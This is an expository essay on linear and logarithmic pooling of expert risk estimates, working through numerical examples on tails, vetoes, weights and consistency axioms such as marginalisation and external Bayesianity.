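# Linear and Logarithmic Pooling of Expert Risk Estimates, and the Disclosure of Individual Judgments

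## What does it mean to pool expert probabilities?

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities for the same thing into one. It is used when people must act on a risk despite having little data about it, such as the rupture of a reactor's cooling pipes, the course of the climate, or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Analysts in these fields use a structured procedure called expert elicitation to obtain probabilities from a panel of experts. They then combine the panel's judgments into a single figure or curve, called the aggregate. The two most common rules for doing this are the linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves, and the logarithmic pool, which averages them on a log scale. The two usually give similar results for middling probabilities. But if one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and another puts it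 at one in a million, the linear pool gives a result about fifty times higher than the logarithmic pool.

### Why several experts, and why one number

To revise its rule on how large a pipe break a reactor's design must withstand, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed to know how often breaks of each size happen. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) supplied the estimates. A loss-of-coolant accident is a breach that lets out the water cooling the core. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2005), the US government's official journal, such accidents are too rare, and the modelling too complex, for either data or engineering analysis of how pipes fail to be fully suitable. The study's team therefore turned to a panel of 12 experts.

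A panel has an advantage over one good expert because its members have seen different things. As Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling*, you usually learn a colleague's conclusion without the evidence behind it, as when a doctor tells you what is probably causing your symptoms but doesn't show you the test data. A strict Bayesian would treat the colleague's opinion as evidence and update on it. A pooling rule is a substitute for this update, which requires prior probabilities for what the colleague might have concluded that you may well not have.

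Expert probabilities are merged because the decision or calculation that uses them needs a single probability or distribution. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a meteorologist whose hurricane models give 10%, 25% and 70% for a direct hit on Miami. The governor, who must decide whether to evacuate, wants one figure. A safety rule that compares an accident frequency with a limit also needs one figure, and a simulation may accept only one distribution for each uncertain quantity. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), add that pooling can be used to score a group's joint predictions against what happened. They also describe representing the group's opinion as an interval instead of a single figure, such as 20% to 40% when one person says 20% and another says 40%. The interval loses less information, but if a decision threshold falls inside it, someone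 still has to decide which side of the threshold to act on.

### What the experts supply

For a yes-or-no event, such as whether the hurricane hits Miami, each expert gives a single probability. For a quantity, such as the number of deaths or of accidents per year, each expert gives a whole distribution, often summarized by its 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and the other two percentiles mark the extremes. Tregoning and colleagues represented each distribution by those three figures and the mean.

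An expert who is unsure of an accident's frequency treats it as an unknown quantity and puts a probability distribution over it, even though a frequency such as "once in ten thousand years" looks like a probability itself. Elkin and Pettigrew use "pooling" only for probabilities. To get a group's estimate of the distance from Bristol to Rotterdam, they would pool the members' probabilities for each possible distance and then take the expected value, which differs from averaging the members' best guesses in kilometres.

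### The two rules

Suppose $n$ experts assign probabilities to the same list of mutually exclusive outcomes, known as the partition. Expert $i$ gives outcome $j$ the probability $p_i(j)$ and carries a weight $w_i$; the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(j) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i(j)$$

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled to total one:

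$$p_{\text{log}}(j) = \frac{\prod_{i} p_i(j)^{w_i}}{\sum_{k} \prod_{i} p_i(k)^{w_i}}$$

With two experts and equal weights, the geometric average is the square root of the product. Neyman works through an example of logarithmic pooling with two weather forecasters, and the table shows the linear pool alongside it.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 100% |
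| Forecaster 2 | 75% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| Linear pool | 67.5% | 20.5% | 12% | 100% |
| Geometric mean, before rescaling | 67.1% | 13.4% | 8.9% | 89.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 75% | 15% | 10% | 100% |

In the cloudy column, the arithmetic mean of 36% and 5% is 20.5%. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.05}$, or 13.4%, and dividing it by the total of the geometric means across all outcomes, 0.894, raises it to 15%. The second forecaster's 5% lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If any expert gives an outcome zero probability, its logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the others think. Neyman therefore defines the rule only for experts who give every outcome some chance. Pettigrew and Weisberg require only at least one outcome that both parties consider possible.

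Because of the rescaling, the logarithmic pool depends on how the outcomes are divided. If we merge "cloudy" and "rainy" into "not sunny", the forecasters still give sunshine 60% and 75%, but the logarithmic pool for sunshine drops from 75% to 68%. The linear pool stays at 67.5%. This is why Pettigrew and Weisberg define the geometric version only over a specified partition, and a report that uses it must list the outcomes along with the pooled probabilities.

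The linear pool is the default in most fields, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes it as the prevalent method. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), trace it to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even to Laplace. Genest, Weerahandi and Zidek studied logarithmic pooling in *Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling* (1984). Genest and Zidek surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), which includes an annotated bibliography, and Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler reviewed it for risk analysts in 1999.

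### Yes-or-no events and odds

With only two outcomes the logarithmic pool takes a simpler form. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Divide the pooled "yes" by the pooled "no" and the rescaling factor cancels:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_{i} \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

For a single event, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Its logarithm is the ordinary average of their log-odds, which is where the name comes from.

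Suppose expert A puts the probability of a disaster at 1% and expert B puts it at 0.01%. The linear pool is 0.505%, or about 1 in 198. The experts' odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9,999. The geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 995, which is a probability of 0.1004%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.1000%.

The near match follows from the formula for the logarithmic pool, $G/(G+H)$, where $G$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities and $H$ is the geometric mean of their complements, $1-p_i$. When every expert thinks the event unlikely, $G$ is close to zero and $H$ is close to one, so the denominator is also close to one (here it is 0.996). For rare risks, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities is therefore very close to the logarithmic pool. This shortcut fails for larger probabilities. For the governor's three hurricane forecasts, the raw geometric mean is 26%, the logarithmic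 pool is 31% and the linear pool is 35%. The median, a third common rule, gives 25%. In Dietrich and List's example of a climate panel, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all these rules except the raw geometric mean give 0.5.

There is also a stretched version of the logarithmic pool. Bayes' rule adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, so Neyman reads the ordinary pool as the view of an imaginary expert who received evidence of average strength. If the experts hold separate pieces of evidence, adding makes more sense than averaging. Forecasters therefore sometimes extremise, which means pushing the pooled figure away from a starting probability $p_0$ by letting the weights total more than one. With $\ell$ for log-odds:

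$$\ell(p) = \ell(p_0) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\big(\ell(p_i) - \ell(p_0)\big)$$

For rare events, the pooled probability depends heavily on the starting probability $p_0$. If A and B each have a weight of one and $p_0$ is 1/2, the pooled probability is about 1 in 990,000, far below either expert's estimate. With the same weights and a $p_0$ of 1 in 10,000, it is 1%, because B's estimate equals $p_0$ and A's evidence counts in full.

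### Distributions over a quantity

When each expert supplies a probability density $f_i(\theta)$ over an unknown quantity $\theta$, the formulas carry over almost unchanged. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregations* (2020) sets them side by side:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i f_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad f_{\text{log}}(\theta) = k \prod_{i} f_i(\theta)^{w_i}$$

The constant $k$ makes the area under the curve equal one. Statisticians also call the linear pool of densities a mixture, since it describes picking an expert at random and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution.

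Quantile averaging takes the value each expert gives for a percentile, say the 95th, and averages those values. Repeating this for every percentile gives the combined distribution. The linear pool instead averages the experts' probabilities of falling below each value. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two methods in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) and showed that the results have the same mean but that quantile averaging always gives the lower variance. Roger Cooke pointed out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022) that quantile averaging amounts to a harmonic mean of the experts' densities, each taken at that expert's own value for the percentile. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) applies the median to distributions by taking the middle of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each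 value.

The word "geometric" can be confusing here because it can describe two different operations. The nuclear study's group estimates came from what Tregoning and colleagues call geometric-mean aggregation. According to the Federal Register notice, the team took the geometric mean of the 12 experts' medians, then did the same separately for their means, 5th percentiles and 95th percentiles. A logarithmic pool multiplies whole densities together rather than combining summary figures, and it generally gives a different result.

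An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Expert A's median for the frequency of some accident is 100 per million reactor-years, with the 5th and 95th percentiles a factor of 10 below and above it. Expert B's median is 1 per million reactor-years, with the same percentiles a factor of 100 below and above it. Both distributions are lognormal, meaning bell-shaped on a log scale. All the rules below weight the experts equally.

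| Accidents per million reactor-years | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expert B | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Linear pool of densities | 0.03 | 22 | 650 |
| Logarithmic pool of densities | 2.2 | 40 | 730 |
| Geometric mean of the summary figures | 0.3 | 10 | 320 |
| Quantile averaging | 5 | 50 | 550 |

Two of these rows could each be reported as "the geometric aggregate", yet their medians differ fourfold. The logarithmic pool is closer to A's estimate because A's curve is narrower, so multiplying by it suppresses the low values that B finds plausible. On the log scale, each expert's median is weighted by one over the squared spread, so A's gets four times the weight of B's even though the formal weights are equal. The geometric mean of the summary figures weights the experts equally, however certain each is. For percentiles, this is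 quantile averaging on the logarithm of the frequency. If A and B were lognormal with the same spread, the two rows would be identical, which may be partly why people treat them as one method.

### Weights

Most of the examples so far give the experts equal weight. Dietrich and List note that weights can instead reflect competence, and that the choice depends on the purpose of the aggregate. Equal weights are natural if it should represent the panel fairly, but more competent members ought to count for more if it should get as close to the truth as possible. In the linear pool, each expert must have the same weight on every outcome, because otherwise the pooled probabilities may not sum to one.

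Performance-based weighting tries to measure each expert's competence. In Cooke's version, the analyst scores experts on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and on information, which is how concentrated their distributions are. The analyst scores information as well because an expert can look well calibrated by giving very wide ranges.

Weights matter more for the logarithmic pool than many users may expect. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, warn that its result depends heavily on them, as the two-expert disaster example shows. If A, who said 1%, has a weight of 0.8 and B, who said 0.01%, has a weight of 0.2, the linear pool is 0.80% and the logarithmic pool is 0.40%. Swapping the weights reduces the linear pool to 0.21%, about a quarter of its previous value,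 and the logarithmic pool to 0.025%, about a sixteenth.

### Discussion instead of a formula

A panel can also discuss its estimates instead of applying a formula. Robert Winkler's 1968 paper *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* presents both mathematical formulas and feedback with group discussion as ways to reach a single distribution that a decision-maker can use. In a discussion, members may learn facts they lacked and revise their own numbers, which cannot happen when a formula is simply applied to their estimates. Discussion also changes what the final figure means. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members adopt only when they speak or act for the group, from a consensus, which they take on as their own opinion. A formula applied to unchanged opinions yields a compromise at most. A panel can combine the two methods by discussing the evidence first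 and then pooling members' probabilities if they still disagree.

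## How do the two rules change the mean, the spread and the tails?

For a rare catastrophe, the linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimates, while the logarithmic pool responds about equally to the same proportional change in a low or a high estimate. When the experts supply whole distributions, the linear pool keeps every expert's peak and tail, but the logarithmic pool keeps mainly the region where the distributions overlap. Small invented panels, with experts weighted equally unless stated otherwise, show how large these differences can be.

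### Five experts and one catastrophe

Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The linear pool is the average of these, 2.42%, or about 1 in 41. The logarithmic pool uses the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 9, 1 to 99 (twice), 1 to 999 and 1 to 9,999. That mean is 1 to 245, a probability of 0.41%. The median estimate is 1%. The linear pool is about six times the logarithmic pool and higher than four of the five estimates.

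| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 2.42% | 0.41% | 1% |
| Without the 10% expert | 0.53% | 0.18% | 0.55% |
| Without the 0.01% expert | 3.03% | 1.02% | 1% |

The 10% estimate makes up 83% of the sum of the five estimates, so removing it lowers the linear pool by a factor of 4.6. Removing the 0.01% estimate raises the linear pool by only a quarter, almost entirely because the sum is then divided by four instead of five. The logarithmic pool falls by a factor of 2.3 without the 10% estimate and rises by a factor of 2.5 without the 0.01% estimate.

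The contrast is sharper when an answer is changed than when it is removed. If the lowest expert says one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the linear pool is still 2.42%, but the logarithmic pool drops tenfold, to 0.041%, because the estimate fell by a factor of 100,000 and the fifth root of 100,000 is 10. If the highest expert goes from 10% to 50%, the linear pool rises to 10.4%, but the logarithmic pool rises only to 0.63%.

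The linear pool also can't be lower than any one expert's probability times that expert's weight. If one of five equally weighted experts says 10%, the pool is at least 2%, whatever the other four estimate. A single expert can therefore set a panel's mean, a problem that nuclear regulators have met in practice. The logarithmic pool has no such floor, and a single very low estimate can lower it a lot.

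Which of these faults is worse depends on which extreme estimates are credible. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, pool estimates of 0.1% and 50%, and get about 3% with the logarithmic rule and 25% with the linear one. They prefer 3% because a calibrated expert would need strong evidence to say 0.1%, whereas 50% reflects no evidence either way. This argument depends on the experts being calibrated. They show that if the experts aren't, no method of learning the weights from past forecasts can guarantee results close to those of the best weights, because an expert may give a tiny probability to something that then happens, which makes the logarithmic pool's probability far too low as well. Checking the calibration of an expert who says 0.01% a year would take many thousands of comparable forecasts.

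An analyst who trusts neither extreme can leave both out. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, recommends trimmed averages as one protection against extreme forecasts. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five estimates leaves an average of 0.7%. The median uses only the middle estimate, so it would stay at 1% even if the top expert said 90% and the bottom one said one in a billion. This helps if the extreme answers are mistakes, but it loses useful information if one of those experts knows something the rest don't.

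### When one expert says zero

If the fifth expert says zero instead of 0.01%, the logarithmic pool is zero, even though two colleagues say 1% and another says 10%. The linear pool barely changes. The logarithmic pool is zero even if the expert has only 1% of the weight, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Likewise, an expert with any positive weight who says 100% forces the pool to 100%. If one expert says zero and another says 100%, the pool is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

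Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the linear pool to a logical "or" and the logarithmic pool to a logical "and". The linear pool gives an outcome some probability if any expert does, and the logarithmic pool only if they all do. For distributions over a quantity, Carvalho and colleagues point out that the logarithmic pool covers only the range that all the experts' distributions share. If one expert puts all the probability on a single value, so does the pool. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the analyst may exclude an expert whose range is too narrow, but this requires the kind of judgment that the formula was meant to replace.

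*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) adopts the usual restriction to densities that are positive everywhere. This rules out an exact veto, but one expert can still pull the logarithmic pool close to zero. Suppose an analyst replaces the fifth expert's zero with a small positive number. The pool is 0.41% if that number is 0.01%, 0.16% if it is one in a million, and 0.04% if it is one in a billion. The expert gave none of these numbers, so the analyst's choice alone can change the pooled estimate by a factor of about ten.

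Near-vetoes can also be useful. In another example from Neyman and Roughgarden, one expert gives the first of three possible outcomes 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert gives the second outcome 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the first and third. The logarithmic pool puts 94.6% on the third outcome, the only one that neither expert nearly excluded. The linear pool gives it 49.98%, the same as each expert did. If both experts had good evidence for their 0.04% estimates, 94.6% is the more sensible answer.

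Razafindralambo and colleagues study power means, a family of averages that includes the linear pool (order 1), the logarithmic pool (order 0) and rules between the two. At any order above zero, one expert's zero no longer forces the pooled probability to zero. Order one half, for example, averages the square roots of the probabilities, squares the result and rescales it. For the five experts this gives 1.26%, or 1.22% if the last expert says zero.

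### What happens to the mean and the variance

Because the linear pool of distributions is a mixture, its mean is the average of the experts' means. For the variance, note that the average of $\theta^2$ under expert $i$ is $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the expert's mean and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation. Averaging this over the experts and subtracting the square of the pooled mean gives

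$$\mu_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i \mu_i \qquad\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (\mu_i - \mu_{\text{lin}})^2$$

The first term of the variance is the average of the experts' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. Two experts who are each quite certain of different values therefore still produce a wide linear pool. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the same split holds for other measures of uncertainty. For a large class of scoring rules, the disagreement term also equals the linear pool's improvement over its members' average score.

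*Combining Predictive Distributions* proves that the linear pool is too wide if every expert is calibrated and their distributions are not all the same. But if the experts' own ranges are too narrow, the extra width helps correct for that. Whether disagreement should widen the result at all depends on why the experts disagree.

For the logarithmic pool there is no equally general formula, and software usually has to find the spread numerically. Normal distributions are the convenient exception. The exponent of expert $i$'s normal density is $-(\theta-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2$. Raising the density to the power $w_i$ multiplies this exponent by $w_i$, and multiplying the densities together adds the exponents. A sum of quadratics is another quadratic, so the pool is also normal. Matching the coefficients of $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ gives

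$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{log}}} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2} \qquad\qquad \mu_{\text{log}} = \sigma^2_{\text{log}} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i$$

Each expert's mean here counts in proportion to the expert's weight times precision, which is one over the variance. The experts' means do not appear in the formula for the pooled variance. Matching coefficients leaves a constant that contains their disagreement, and rescaling the density to total one removes it.

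Suppose two experts estimate sea-level rise. Expert C expects 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and Expert D expects 100 cm, with a standard deviation of 15 cm. Now suppose D expects 200 cm instead, with the same standard deviation.

| Aggregate (mean ± standard deviation) | D expects 100 cm | D expects 200 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 75 ± 27 cm | 125 ± 76 cm |
| Logarithmic pool | 55 ± 6.7 cm | 65 ± 6.7 cm |
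| Quantile averaging | 75 ± 10 cm | 125 ± 10 cm |

C's standard deviation is a third of D's, so C gets nine times the influence in the logarithmic pool. If C halved that standard deviation, the ratio would be 36 to 1. An overconfident expert can therefore both pull the logarithmic pool towards a wrong value and make it look more certain. When the gap between the experts grows from 50 cm to 150 cm, the pool's stated uncertainty stays at 6.7 cm, so a reader who sees only the aggregate cannot tell that the experts have moved further apart.

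An expert's influence on the logarithmic pool may come from the analysts' assumptions rather than from the expert. Carvalho and colleagues rework an older example in which four experts put the probability that a unit survives at 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%. The linear pool has a mean of 84%, the average of the four estimates, but the equal-weight logarithmic pool has a mean of 90%, which lowers the probability of failure from 16% to 10%. The 95% estimate had by far the narrowest distribution, so it counted most in the logarithmic pool. But the experts had supplied only their means. The analysts who first used the example filled in the rest of each distribution with a rule that makes it as uninformative as the stated mean allows, and this rule produces a narrow distribution for a mean of 95%.

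### Two experts a factor of a thousand apart

Suppose two experts give lognormal distributions for the yearly frequency of an accident. Expert E's median is 1 in a million and expert F's is 1 in a thousand. Both distributions have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so each expert gives about two-thirds probability to frequencies within a factor of 3.2 of their own median.

The mean of a lognormal is its median times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in natural-log units. Here $\sigma$ is half an order of magnitude, which is $0.5 \times \ln 10$, or 1.15, so each expert's mean is 1.94 times the median. The means are therefore 1.94 accidents per million years for E and 1,940 for F. The linear pool's mean is halfway between them, at 971 per million years, or 0.00097 a year. Practically all of E's distribution lies below the pool's 95th percentile, so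 the top 5% of the pool is the top 10% of F's distribution. F's 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above its median, a factor of 4.4, which puts the pool's 95th percentile at 0.0044 a year.

The logarithmic pool gives the same result for a frequency as for its logarithm, because the weights sum to one. It can therefore be calculated on the log scale, where both distributions are normal. The experts are equally precise, so the pool is centred halfway between them on that scale and is as wide as either. Its median is the geometric mean of 1 and 1,000, or 32 per million years. Its mean is 1.94 times the median, or 61 per million years, which is about 0.00006 a year. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, a factor of 6.6, which gives 0.0002 a year.

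| Accidents per million years | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert E | 0.15 | 1 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Expert F | 150 | 1,000 | 1,940 | 6,600 |
| Linear pool | 0.23 | 32 | 971 | 4,400 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.8 | 32 | 61 | 210 |
| Quantile averaging | 75 | 501 | 971 | 3,300 |

For rare accidents, the mean frequency is almost equal to the chance of an accident in the coming year. That chance is about 1 in 1,000 under the linear pool and 1 in 16,000 under the logarithmic pool. Both pools have the same median, so a summary that gives only medians would not show the difference.

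On a log scale, the linear pool has two peaks, one near each expert's median, with a deep valley between them. The logarithmic pool has a single peak where that valley is lowest, at 32 per million years, which is also the linear pool's median. That frequency is three standard deviations from what either expert considers most likely. The logarithmic pool gives 90% probability to the range from 4.8 to 210, but each expert gave that range less than 9%. If one expert is roughly right and the other is wrong, the logarithmic pool puts most of its probability on a range that probably does not contain the true frequency.

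The cause is the rescaling. Before it, the geometric mean of the two densities has a total area of only 1.1%, because they hardly overlap, and rescaling multiplies that area by 90. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for combining experts' distributions, recommends checking a coefficient that measures their overlap. A low value means that pooling may hide a real disagreement, which the analyst should report separately. This warning applies to the linear pool too, since its mean of 971 does not show the two peaks.

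The choice of rule matters more further out in the tail. The linear pool gives a 25% chance that the frequency is above 1 in 1,000 a year, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.13%. For a frequency above 1 in 100 a year, the chances are 1.1% and about 1 in 3.5 million.

The share of the linear pool's variance that comes from disagreement depends on the scale. On the log scale, the experts' own variance is 0.25 and disagreement adds 2.25, which is 90% of the total. On the scale of accidents per year, disagreement contributes only 15%, because F's long upper tail accounts for most of the variance. An analyst who reports this share should therefore state the scale.

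Quantile averaging always has the same mean as the linear pool, but here it has only one peak. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that averaging quantiles preserves the shape of the experts' distributions if they differ only in position and width. Here the result is a lognormal with a median of 501 per million years. It gives almost no probability to the values E considers likely, since even its 5th percentile is eleven times E's 95th. If the analyst averages the logarithms of the quantiles instead, the result coincides with the logarithmic pool, because the two experts have the same spread. Switching to the log scale thus changes the quantile average's mean sixteenfold, although it makes no difference to the logarithmic pool.

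According to *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), averaging quantiles can also give a distribution that is too narrow when the individual distributions are already too narrow. The paper's alternative is to average at an angle between the horizontal and the vertical on a graph of cumulative probability. This keeps the same mean and, under certain assumptions, gives a variance between those of quantile averaging and the linear pool.

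### Power-law tails

Lognormal tails eventually fall off quickly. For the size of wars, epidemics or other disasters, an expert may instead use a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size $x$ falls as $x^{-a}$. A smaller exponent $a$ means a heavier tail, and if $a$ is 1 or less the mean is infinite.

Suppose a disaster has killed at least 1,000 people, and let $x$ be the number of deaths in thousands. Expert G thinks the chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-1}$, and expert H thinks it is $x^{-3}$. The linear pool averages the two chances:

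$$P_{\text{lin}}(X > x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3}$$

For large $x$ the second term is negligible, so the pool's tail is about half of G's, with the same exponent of 1. Half of an infinite mean is infinite, so the pool's mean is infinite for any positive weight on G.

The logarithmic pool combines the experts' densities, $x^{-2}$ for G and $3x^{-4}$ for H. The square root of their product is proportional to $x^{-3}$. Rescaled to total one for $x \geq 1$, this is $2x^{-3}$, so the chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-2}$. The exponent of 2 is the average of the experts' exponents, and the mean is finite, at 2,000 deaths. Carvalho and colleagues show more generally that, for a broad class of distributions known as the exponential family, the logarithmic pool stays in the same family and averages the experts' parameters. Any positive weight on H makes the mean finite. With 90% of the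 weight on G, the exponent is 1.2 and the mean is 6,000 deaths.

| Chance that deaths exceed | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

The infinite mean should not be taken literally, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive. If we cap deaths at 8 billion, the linear pool's mean is about 9,200 and the logarithmic pool's is still about 2,000. The means then differ by less than a factor of five, far less than the two pools' probabilities of the largest disasters differ. But the linear pool's mean depends on the cap, so anyone who calculates expected deaths from a heavy-tailed pool should state the cap they chose.

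The logarithmic pool loses the heavier tail, an effect closely related to its veto, because H gives extreme sizes so little probability that multiplying by H's density suppresses them. Among the power means from order 0 to order 1, only the logarithmic pool loses this tail. At order one half, with equal weights, the pool keeps at least a quarter of G's tail, and the mean is again infinite.

Quantile averaging also keeps the heavier tail when the analyst averages the numbers of deaths, and it gives nearly the same probabilities as the linear pool for very large disasters. Averaging the logarithms of the quantiles gives an exponent of 1.5 and a mean of 3,000 deaths. This method matched the logarithmic pool exactly with the lognormal experts, but here it makes a disaster with more than a million deaths about 32 times as likely as the logarithmic pool does.

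## Which consistency requirements does each rule meet?

The linear pool gives the same result whether an analyst merges outcomes before or after pooling, and the logarithmic pool does so whether the experts take account of shared evidence before or after. Neither rule meets both requirements, and any rule that does must copy one expert. Theorists call such requirements axioms and disagree about whether a panel needs to meet them.

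### Merging outcomes

Suppose two experts estimate the risk of two kinds of catastrophe, a biological one and a loss of control over AI systems, at most one of which will happen. The experts agree on the total risk but disagree completely about where it comes from.

| | Biological catastrophe | Loss of control | Neither | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
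| Expert 2 | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 5.05% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Logarithmic pool over three outcomes | 1.09% | 1.09% | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Logarithmic pool over "catastrophe or not" | | | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The linear pool puts the chance of any catastrophe at 10.1% whichever way the analyst calculates it. With three outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of 10% and 0.1%, which is 1%, for each kind of catastrophe. These two figures and the 89.9% for "neither" add up to 91.9%, so rescaling to 100% raises each 1% to 1.09%. The total chance of catastrophe is then 2.2%, far below the 10.1% that both experts gave.

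The gap comes from the experts' disagreement about the merged outcomes. Let $q_i(j)$ be the share of expert $i$'s catastrophe risk that falls on kind $j$. With equal weights, the pooled odds of a catastrophe are

$$\sqrt{O_1 O_2}\times\frac{S_C}{S_N}, \qquad S_C=\sum_{j}\sqrt{q_1(j)\,q_2(j)}$$

where $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the experts' odds of any catastrophe. $S_C$ is one if the experts divide the risk in the same way and falls towards zero as their divisions diverge. $S_N$ is the same measure for the outcomes without a catastrophe. Here $S_C$ is 0.198 and $S_N$ is one, because "neither" is a single outcome, so the pooled odds are about a fifth of what each expert gave. Mennen, in the discussion of *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, traces a similar puzzle to the same cause.

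The way the analyst divides the outcomes can also raise the pooled figure. Suppose the analyst keeps "catastrophe" whole but splits "no catastrophe" into continued AI progress and a slowdown. Expert 1 gives these 89% and 0.9%, and Expert 2 gives the reverse. The logarithmic pool then puts the chance of a catastrophe at 36%. Both experts still put that chance at 10.1%, but the pooled figure can be 2%, 10% or 36% depending on how the outcomes are divided.

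A pooling rule satisfies what statisticians call marginalisation if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same answer as merging them afterwards. This is equivalent to requiring that an event's pooled probability depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List argue that this is useful in practice because whoever sets the questions can't change the pooled chance of snow by adding a question about hail.

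The linear pool is nearly the only rule that meets this requirement. McConway proved in 1981 that with three or more outcomes, a rule that commutes with merging has to be a weighted average. Christian Genest's *Pooling operators with the marginalization property* (1984) allows one addition, a fixed distribution that no expert supplied, to which the analyst gives some of the weight. This addition is excluded by a further condition, unanimity, which requires the pool to give the same distribution as the experts when they all agree.

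But a rule that uses only the probabilities of the merged event can discard useful information. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a Mr. X who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors, who also tell him how likely they think it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes that idea seriously, Mr. X should ignore that professor on the question of residence too, which he could not know from the probabilities for New Jersey and California alone.

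Dietrich and List also doubt that the requirement makes sense for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", and "any catastrophe" is arguably such a combination. If Expert 1 has studied loss of control and Expert 2 specializes in pandemics, each has good grounds for a 0.1% estimate, and 2.2% is a sensible total. If they merely have different hunches about which risk is larger, it is hard to justify overruling their agreement on the total.

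### Updating on shared evidence

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01% and a pessimist puts it at 1%. Both then see a warning sign that is 100 times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by 100, which brings the optimist to 0.99% and the pessimist to 50.3%.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33.7% | 25.6% |
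| Logarithmic pool | 9.1% | 9.1% |

A rule that gives the same answer in both columns is externally Bayesian, a term Albert Madansky introduced in 1964. The logarithmic pool meets this requirement. Updating multiplies each expert's probability for outcome $j$ by the same likelihood $L(j)$. Pooling then raises each $L(j)$ to the power $w_i$ and multiplies the results, which gives $L(j)$ to the power of the summed weights. The weights sum to one, so the result is $L(j)$ itself, which means the evidence is counted once, as it would be if the experts' probabilities were pooled before updating.

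If both experts had a weight of one, as in the stretched pool, the same warning would count twice and multiply the odds by 10,000. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) contrasts this double counting with the undercounting that occurs when only one expert has seen the evidence. If each expert has a weight of one half, the logarithmic pool then multiplies the odds by only 10. Dietrich and List therefore propose a separate axiom for private evidence, individualwise Bayesianity. It requires one expert's evidence to count in full, whether that expert learns it before pooling or the group learns it afterwards. Only rules that multiply the experts' probabilities without averaging them satisfy this axiom.

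If the order of pooling and updating matters, someone who controls when evidence comes out can influence the result. Elkin and Pettigrew give a legal example in which a company's board is liable for an injury if its collective probability of that injury was above some threshold. Under the linear pool, the verdict could depend on whether the court pools the directors' opinions before or after updating them on what the board knew.

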